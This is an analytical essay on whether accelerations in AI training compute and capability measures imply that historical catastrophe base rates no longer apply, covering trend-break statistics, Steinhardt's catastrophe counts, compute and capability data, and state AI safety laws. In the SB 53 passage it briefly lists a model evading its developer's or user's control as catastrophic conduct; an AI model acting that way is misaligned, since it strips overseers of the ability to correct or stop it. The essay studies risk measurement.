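# Do breaks in AI compute and capability trends imply a break in the rate of catastrophe?

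## What is the inference, and what is a catastrophe rate?

Developers train a modern artificial intelligence (AI) model by having a computer adjust the numbers inside it, using an enormous number of arithmetic operations, until it does its tasks well. Around 2010, the number of operations used to train the leading models began to grow much faster than before, and several measures of what trained models can do sped up in 2024 and again by 2026. Some people conclude from this that nobody should now rely on the historical frequencies of wars, plagues and other catastrophes, because those frequencies come from a world without such models. Sceptics answer that a change in what goes into AI, or in what it can do, need not change how often great harm occurs.

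The two camps can look at the same graphs of AI progress and agree on every point in them. Written out, the inference runs:

1. The series that track AI's training compute and its capabilities have broken from their earlier trends.
2. The rate of catastrophe depends on what those series track, closely enough that a break in them brings a break in the rate.
3. So past frequencies of catastrophe no longer guide us.

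Premise 2 is the one in dispute. Few people would reject a weak reading of it, that AI capability has some bearing on some kinds of harm, but the conclusion does not follow from that reading. Suppose the catastrophe rate is λ = f(C, D), where C is AI capability and D is everything else that matters, such as safeguards, the number of people who want to do damage, and how widely people use the systems. A jump in C changes λ only where f varies with C, and a shift in D can cancel some or all of the effect. The conclusion also doesn't specify whether the rate rises or falls. Someone could accept all three lines and expect the new rate to be lower, for example because AI helps to prevent famines.

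### Breaks, and the series that can have them

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series of measurements, and it appears as a shift in the level of the series or in its slope. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) modelled the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in level and the slowdown after the oil shock of 1973 as a change in slope.

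For a small example, take a test score that starts at 100 and gains 5 points a year. A level break in the fourth year might add 15 points once, after which the old pace resumes: 100, 105, 110, 130, 135, 140. A slope break in the same year might double the yearly gain: 100, 105, 110, 120, 130, 140. Both versions reach 140 in year six, and someone who saw only that year's figure could not tell them apart. By year ten the first stands at 160 and the second at 180. (Training compute grows by multiplication, so analysts usually take its logarithm first. The slope is then a growth rate.)

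The general form, which Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, use for their review of the methods, is

y_t = x_t′β + z_t′δ_j + u_t.

Here y_t is the measured quantity at time t, x_t and z_t are the variables that help explain it, and u_t is noise. The coefficients β stay the same throughout, while δ_j takes a new value in each regime j, the stretch between two breaks. The analyst usually does not know the break dates, so picks those that minimize the total squared error.

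On this definition, a break is a change in the coefficients of a particular equation. If δ changed in an equation for training compute, we can't infer anything from that about the coefficients in an equation for deaths. Statisticians can test for a common break across several series, but they need enough usable observations in each one.

Calling something a break also requires judgment. Perron concluded that most of the economic series he studied fluctuate around a stable trend, but that conclusion depends on treating the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil price shock as events from outside the ordinary process. A reader who saw them as unusually large draws from an unchanged process could reject it.

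The inference goes from input and capability series to a harm series. An *input series* measures what goes into AI, chiefly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A *capability series* measures what AI systems can do in tests. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The evaluation group METR publishes another, the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time. A *harm series* counts real-world damage in deaths, dollars or incidents.

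Breaks are harder to detect in harm series because the events are few. If serious incidents of some type went from an average of two a year to five, that would be a large level break. But even if the average stayed at two, chance alone would produce no incidents in about one year in seven, and five or more in about one year in nineteen. An analyst would need several years of data to be confident that anything had changed, and far more for events that happen once a century.

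### A rate needs a severity

A catastrophe rate is the expected number of catastrophes per year above a stated severity. Insurers have a standard way to model this, and Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, adapt it to AI. In its simplest form, the compound Poisson process, total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events arrive at an average of ν a year, the rate of events worse than some severity s is

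λ(s) = ν × P(Z > s).

If ten harmful events happen each year and one in 500 is large enough to count as a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate is 0.02 a year, or two a century on average. AI could double that rate by doubling either the number of events or the share that become catastrophes. The simple model also assumes that ν is constant over time, which anyone who accepts the inference would deny.

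The catastrophe rate λ depends on the severity s, so a claim that the rate has broken means little unless it specifies s. People who discuss AI use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. California's SB 53 is the first US state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also have done one of several things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer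 or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same thresholds and the same list.

New York's act, as originally signed in December 2025, defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The March 2026 amendment replaced this with California's wording, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An incident that seriously injured 70 people would have fallen below the first threshold but above the second. Anyone who counted incidents under New York's definition and changed the threshold when the legislature did would have created a level break in the series even if nothing else had changed.

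The legal definition also matters for premise 2 because both laws cover only "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As training compute grows, more models pass that threshold, and more of the harm AI causes qualifies. The number of catastrophes counted under these laws could therefore rise with compute even if AI systems as a whole did no more damage.

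### The historical count

Events that kill a noticeable share of humanity are at the other end of the scale. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted these events to get a base rate, the historical frequency of an event in a chosen class of cases, used as the starting estimate for new ones. The inference most directly concerns his figure.

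Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. He left out technological disasters, because their death tolls were much smaller, and genocides, because the war tolls already included most of them. For each event, he divided total deaths by world population at its start. His broad list contains the 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity (33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters). His strict list keeps only the 17 that killed at least 1% in less than a decade (8 famines, 5 wars and 4 epidemics).

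Steinhardt calculates his rates from 1500 onward because older records are sparse. Since then there have been 51 catastrophes on the broad definition, about one a decade, and 11 on the strict one, about 0.02 a year. Among events that kill more than 1% of humanity, an event ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. That implies a rate of 0.002 a year for events that kill 10% of humanity, or about a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

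| Threshold | Size with 8 billion people alive | What counts | Historical rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Listed conduct by a frontier AI model | No published series |
| 0.1% of humanity | 8 million deaths | Wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour, natural disasters | 0.08 |
| 1% of humanity | 80 million deaths | The same | 0.02 |
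| 10% of humanity | 800 million deaths | The same | 0.002 |

The population rows cover events that lasted less than a decade, and their rates can't be extrapolated down to the top row. The 1/severity rule would predict 0.2 events a year at the 0.1% mark, but Steinhardt found only 0.08, perhaps because people recorded fewer of the smaller events or because the true curve has a different shape. At 50 deaths, the rule would predict more than 30,000 catastrophes a year, or around 90 a day. A break at one severity is therefore poor evidence of a break at another, and anyone who cites a billion-dollar AI incident against Steinhardt's 0.002 is comparing events of different severity.

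The figure of 0.002 is uncertain. One event per five centuries, drawn from a record of about five centuries, amounts to a single expected case, so the estimate depends more on the fitted curve than on a count. The underlying rate may not have been steady, either. For 1500 to 1900, Steinhardt found no reason to reject a constant rate in two statistical tests. The record shows many more catastrophes in the century after 1850, which he suspects is mostly due to better record-keeping. He counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half. If the harm series has a recent break, it is a downward one that began around 1950, decades before the surge in AI compute.

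Steinhardt considers the objection that the present differs too much from the past for base rates to be informative. He answers that people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe in his sense, so the arrival of a new one cannot by itself change the estimate much. A technology that resembles past causes of mass death could change it more, and he thinks AI does resemble them, because it can copy itself and may come to coordinate and seek power as groups of humans do. He expects AI to raise the rate. The best-known advocate of using the base rate therefore accepts some form of premise 2, though he reaches it by comparing AI with past causes of mass death rather than by pointing to a break in a trend.

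Steinhardt also leaves open whether years are the right unit. World GDP has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If each doubling brought a fixed number of catastrophes, the last century should have had far more of them per decade than earlier ones, and faster economic growth would raise the yearly rate almost automatically. He writes that this does not look true of his data so far, and that he would like to see a fuller analysis.

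### Why AI has almost no record of its own

There have been no AI catastrophes at Steinhardt's severities either before or after the breaks, so comparing the counts gives only weak evidence about premise 2. If AI catastrophes that kill 1% of humanity happened at a steady rate of 0.19 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in the 16 years since 2010. The record is therefore consistent with any rate from zero to about one every five years, and the top of that range is more than nine times the historical rate from all causes together.

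Official counts at the lower legal thresholds are about to begin. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, which include harm from catastrophic risks. New York's regulator must start publishing its own a year later.

Carpenter and colleagues describe a more basic problem than a short record. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined yet. A regulator who worries that a new drug will harm the liver knows what liver damage looks like and only has to estimate how often it will occur. With advanced AI, many of the things that could go wrong have not been identified, so insurers cannot fill in the loss distribution in their formula. Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams write detailed scenarios and that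 underwriters then estimate the odds and losses for each. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 government exercise, they estimated their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads caesium-137 over Atlanta.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that past frequencies cannot give the odds of human extinction through AI, because it has no reference class. They contrast it with asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size, so they can work out the rate of giant impacts that no one has seen. No comparable law connects small AI accidents to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept something close to line 3 without needing lines 1 or 2. On their view, historical frequencies were never a guide to this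 risk, so a break in compute could not have made them worse. But their argument concerns extinction, and it has less force against an estimate for, say, AI-assisted cyberattacks, where there are many past cases.

Estimates vary very widely because there is so little record to check them against. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. No count of past AI catastrophes could have shown either group to be wrong. Anyone defending premise 2 therefore has to argue from the input and capability series, where measurements are plentiful, and from harm series for smaller or older dangers.

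## What changed in the growth of training compute?

The evidence that training compute broke from its trend comes mainly from one dataset. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 "milestone" machine-learning systems published between 1952 and 2022 and estimated how many operations each took to train. To count as a milestone, a system had to advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations. Where a publication gave no compute figure, they estimated it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

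For each period they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute,

log₁₀ C = a + b·t,

with t in years. The slope b is then in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and the doubling time is 3.61/b months. To get intervals, they refitted each line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, and each time multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for mistakes in it.

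| Period and group | Systems | Orders of magnitude per year (95% interval) | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 0.2 (0.1–0.2) | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale | 72 | 0.6 (0.4–0.9) | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale | 16 | 0.4 (0.2–0.5) | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) |

Over twelve years, growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year multiplies compute by about 250, while growth of 0.6 multiplies it by about 16 million. By 2022, training compute was therefore roughly 60,000 times (4.8 orders of magnitude) higher than it would have been if the old trend had continued.

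That figure is sensitive to rounding. The doubling times of 21.3 and 5.7 months, which are rounded less heavily than the slopes, give a factor of about 370,000. If the old trend was as fast and the new one as slow as the intervals allow (doubling times of 17 and 9 months), the factor is only about 185. The size of the break is very uncertain, but it is large even in this most cautious case.

### How firm is the break?

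Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute began to grow faster around 2010 but did not jump, which is a break in slope without a break in level. Without a jump, the starting date is hard to fix, and they chose it from the history of the field instead of estimating it from the data. Many accounts start the era of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in 2012, when an image classifier called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because researchers were by then training large models on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The choice barely affects the slope, since with all models included the doubling time is 5.6 months from a 2010 start and 5.7 months from a 2012 start.

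The old trend is based on 19 systems in 58 years, about one every three years. Their training compute spans some ten orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error in a few of them would not change the slope much. But so few points could miss a short burst of faster growth in the middle of the period.

The evidence for a separate large-scale group is much weaker. The group begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and looks like a level break, but only for the most expensive projects. Sevilla and colleagues first picked its members by eye, then set a statistical cut-off that reproduced their selection. Looser cut-offs raise the number of large-scale systems since 2016 from 20 to 32 and the doubling time of their compute from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The paper estimates the group's compute at 10 to 100 times that of other systems in one place and 100 to 1,000 times in another, and Sevilla and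 colleagues write that they are not confident in the distinction at all. Epoch AI now fits a single trend line to 428 notable models since 2010.

Earlier estimates of the pace of growth differed by a factor of seven or more. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, used 15 systems to estimate that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems and argued that growth had since stalled, with a doubling time of over two years. His reason was that the language model GPT-3 in 2020 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

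Sevilla and colleagues nearly reproduced the 3.4-month doubling time. When they restricted their own data to the period from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got 3.7 months. They explain the conflict by saying that both earlier studies fitted one trend line to two groups of models, so the arrival of a few huge projects made growth seem to speed up and then stop.

Another explanation is that one data point was wrong. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, but Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10^20, less than 1/200 as much. If the lower figure is right, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and Lyzhov's comparison is no longer evidence of a stall. The largest run in Epoch's table through 2017 is instead Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016. Compute doubled about every 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT and about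 every eight months from GNMT to GPT-3. Early growth is still rapid on these figures, but because the trend is drawn through only the record runs, revising one of them turns the later halt into a slowdown.

### Money and parallel chips

Before 2010, compute per model roughly followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If it had kept to that pace after 2012, it would have grown about sevenfold by the time of AlphaGo Zero. Amodei and Hernandez credited some of the growth beyond that to chips designed for AI, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the notable results they examined used between one and eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100. After that, new methods of splitting up the work, Google's custom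 chips and faster connections between machines made it possible to use even more compute.

A 2019 addendum to OpenAI's post extended its data on training compute back to 1959. AI funding had gone through several booms and busts by 2012, but OpenAI found that these had little effect on the compute used to train models at the time.

Recent growth in training compute has also come mostly from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The last two rates multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from extra spending and one-quarter from better chip performance per dollar.

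Some of the extra money pays for longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027. Growth in training compute could slow after that unless developers buy chips faster.

Around 2010, people became able and willing to invest more in a single model. An investment trend can change whenever investors change their minds. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although nothing about chips had changed.

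It is also unclear what such a trend implies about AI itself. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel replied that the OpenAI post's data could as easily suggest that very capable systems would arrive later as that they would arrive sooner, which was the usual conclusion. If past progress took far more compute than people had thought, then each unit of compute produced less progress than they had thought.

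### Growth since 2022

Training compute has continued to grow at the faster rate. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI reports growth of 4.4-fold a year in its headline and 4.7-fold in its regression table (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2). At either rate, compute doubles about every five and a half months, almost the same as Sevilla and colleagues found with data to early 2022. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year, with an interval of four to six. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

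Other compute series have moved differently. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Whether growth in compute appears to have recently sped up, slowed down or continued as before therefore depends on which series is used.

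Estimates for individual models have also become less reliable, because the leading companies stopped publishing how much compute they use. Epoch AI states that it assumes its estimates are unbiased, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that outsiders' estimates for Claude models had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

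"Most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied in that thread that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the smaller Opus 4 models, and now thinks they took perhaps a quarter of that. The disclosure therefore shows that a developer can reach the frontier with models that used much less compute than the largest known run, but it doesn't show that the largest runs have stopped growing.

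### What does a compute series still measure?

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The usual measure that combines compute and algorithms is *effective compute*, E = C × A, where C is the number of operations and A is the number of base-year operations each one is worth. If C grows fivefold a year and A threefold, E grows fifteenfold, and compute accounts for about 59% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms contribute more than half only when A grows faster than C. Epoch AI's current growth rate for C in frontier models is fivefold a year, so A would need to grow faster than that.

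Estimates of algorithmic progress vary. The standard estimate, from 2024, is threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, cites that figure but estimates between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, which would cut compute's share of progress to between 28% and 37%. However, this estimate measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which may differ from the rate of progress at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates that are higher than the earlier work but broadly consistent with it, and Epoch AI concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Kaplan's statement fits the upper part of this range. He has data that nobody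 outside Anthropic can check, but they cover only Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms. METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute in this model, so slower compute growth means slower time horizon growth. The model excludes the possibility that software could keep improving itself without more hardware, in which case data on compute growth would be least informative.

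Data on training runs show how much compute developers used to train individual models. They leave out the compute used in earlier experiments and are a weak guide to how capable the models are. Kaplan considers pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training) a better guide to capability than total compute, though it also has flaws.

Better algorithms can keep a very capable model below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws, which creates a problem for the official harm counts due to begin in 2027. If a Claude model below the threshold contributed to a catastrophe, the counts would exclude the event, so they could fall while the damage grew. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI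 models, has already escaped regulation in this way. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

The dates also fit the inference poorly. The growth rate of training compute changed around 2010, whereas the accelerations in capability that people now cite came in 2024 and 2026, when frontier training runs were growing at about the same rate as before. METR examined the 2026 acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. If METR is right, the acceleration would not have been visible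 in data on training compute alone.

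## Did AI capabilities break from trend, and which measures show it?

Several capability series broke from trend, but on different dates, and some that might have moved together did not. The evidence for a break in 2024 comes mostly from the ECI and METR's time horizon, while evidence for another in 2026 comes mostly from internal data at Anthropic and OpenAI. The ECI and the time horizon both use statistical models to turn test results into one number, so whether they show a speedup depends partly on how those models work.

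### How the ECI and the time horizon work

A single benchmark can track progress only for a while, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. To get a longer series, Epoch AI links many benchmarks through item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who sat different exams. In its two-parameter version, the expected score of model i on benchmark j is

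p_ij = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The analyst chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores, and a model can get a θ without taking every test. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

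On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 per point, a model with an ability of 130 would score 27%, one at 140 would score 50%, one at 150 73%, and one at 160 88%. Each step is ten points of ability, but the last raises the score by only 15 percentage points, while the first two each raise it by 23.

For the time horizon, METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve for each model,

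P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon fails at half of all two-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes.

The human completion times are a weak point in METR's time horizons. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact, which ignores failed attempts and the uncertainty of a small sample. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because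 an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. METR may also have assigned its strongest human testers to the hardest tasks, which would affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

### The break of 2024

The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, a 90% acceleration by Epoch AI's estimate. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (a 3.3-fold increase per year), but for more recent models they have doubled about every four months or less (about eightfold or more per year). Epoch AI estimates that growth in time horizons accelerated by only 40%, in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

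A line with a kink in it always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit is weak evidence of a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, reports a stricter test, in which each curve had to predict data that the analysts had held back. It covers four metrics:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks;
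- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric, where y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change once |
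| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a single break between them | Can change once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

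Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for success. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to only the early data, which for the ECI meant models up to June 2024. It measured how far each curve missed the later scores, then added one more observation to the training data and repeated the process. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the six months after the training data ended. Its broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, which included using only record-setting models and using all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, a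 check it describes as approximate and not a formal test.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of the four metrics have accelerated since 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted the metrics best overall. In that fit, reasoning models show a one-off jump (a change in level) and then progress two to three times as fast as other models (a change in slope). Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate, and the test cannot fully separate a sudden break from a gradual speed-up.

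Scores on the WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on these conditions in recent training. The data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break.

Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating metrics draw mostly on mathematics and programming. Developers have aimed for gains in both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The three results are also not independent confirmations, because a training method that improved only mathematics and programming could produce all of them.

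### Was it reasoning models?

The estimated break in the ECI came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for other models. But its scores suggest that progress had already sped up by then. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus 126.5 in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 in June, a gain of 3.5 points in less than four months.

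The date of the break is uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 121 to 130. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at around the same time, and neither change began exactly when the first model marketed as a reasoning model went on sale. This uncertainty casts less doubt on whether a break occurred than on what caused it, and therefore on how long the faster pace should last.

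In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that the acceleration will last. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. Epoch AI's test did not cover this possibility, because none of the smooth curves in it can level off. But the first half of an S-curve looks like an acceleration, and there is usually too little early data to tell where the curve will bend. The ECI, a different measure, showed no levelling in the first half of 2026. The record rose from 156.2 in February to 162.5 in June, a rate of about 18 points a year.

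### Anthropic's acceleration

METR's November 2026 assessment used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method, explains that a developer can combine internal and public benchmarks in such an index. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

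The AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1, which is almost no break, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the AECI understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

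Some of the acceleration may be a one-time jump. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph and suggested that Anthropic's models improved a lot at once when it introduced the larger Mythos models, then kept improving at 1.63 times their earlier pace. METR had ruled out a jump with no change in slope, but not a jump followed by a steeper slope.

Epoch AI's public scores support the same conclusion. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate is about 16 points a year, so more than half of the apparent acceleration comes from one release. Fable is among Anthropic's biggest models, and a company can introduce a larger model once without permanently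 changing its pace of improvement.

On LessWrong, nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) also challenges the idea of two accelerations. nostalgebraist argues that the frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster and overtook the rest. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Progress is not about four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if the same process had sped up twice.

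The public scores fit this account. Anthropic gained about 12 points a year from February to October 2024 and about 13.5 over the following eleven months, so its trend barely changed when the industry's did. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later.

METR explains the pace since then differently. It guesses that AI assistance with research accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. The disagreement matters because the cause affects how long the acceleration could last. A new training method speeds up a company's progress once, and the effect may fade as the method matures. If AI systems are doing more and more of the research that improves them, progress could keep accelerating.

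Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to be speeding up researchers if METR is right that AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to produce that doubling. Algorithmic progress requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten to allow for ideas getting harder to find, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. But the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it cannot test nostalgebraist's alternative. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the doubling to AI, along with other evidence.

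### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Its loss on a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words) is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 40% on a geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

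In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had measured on the same held-out data from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

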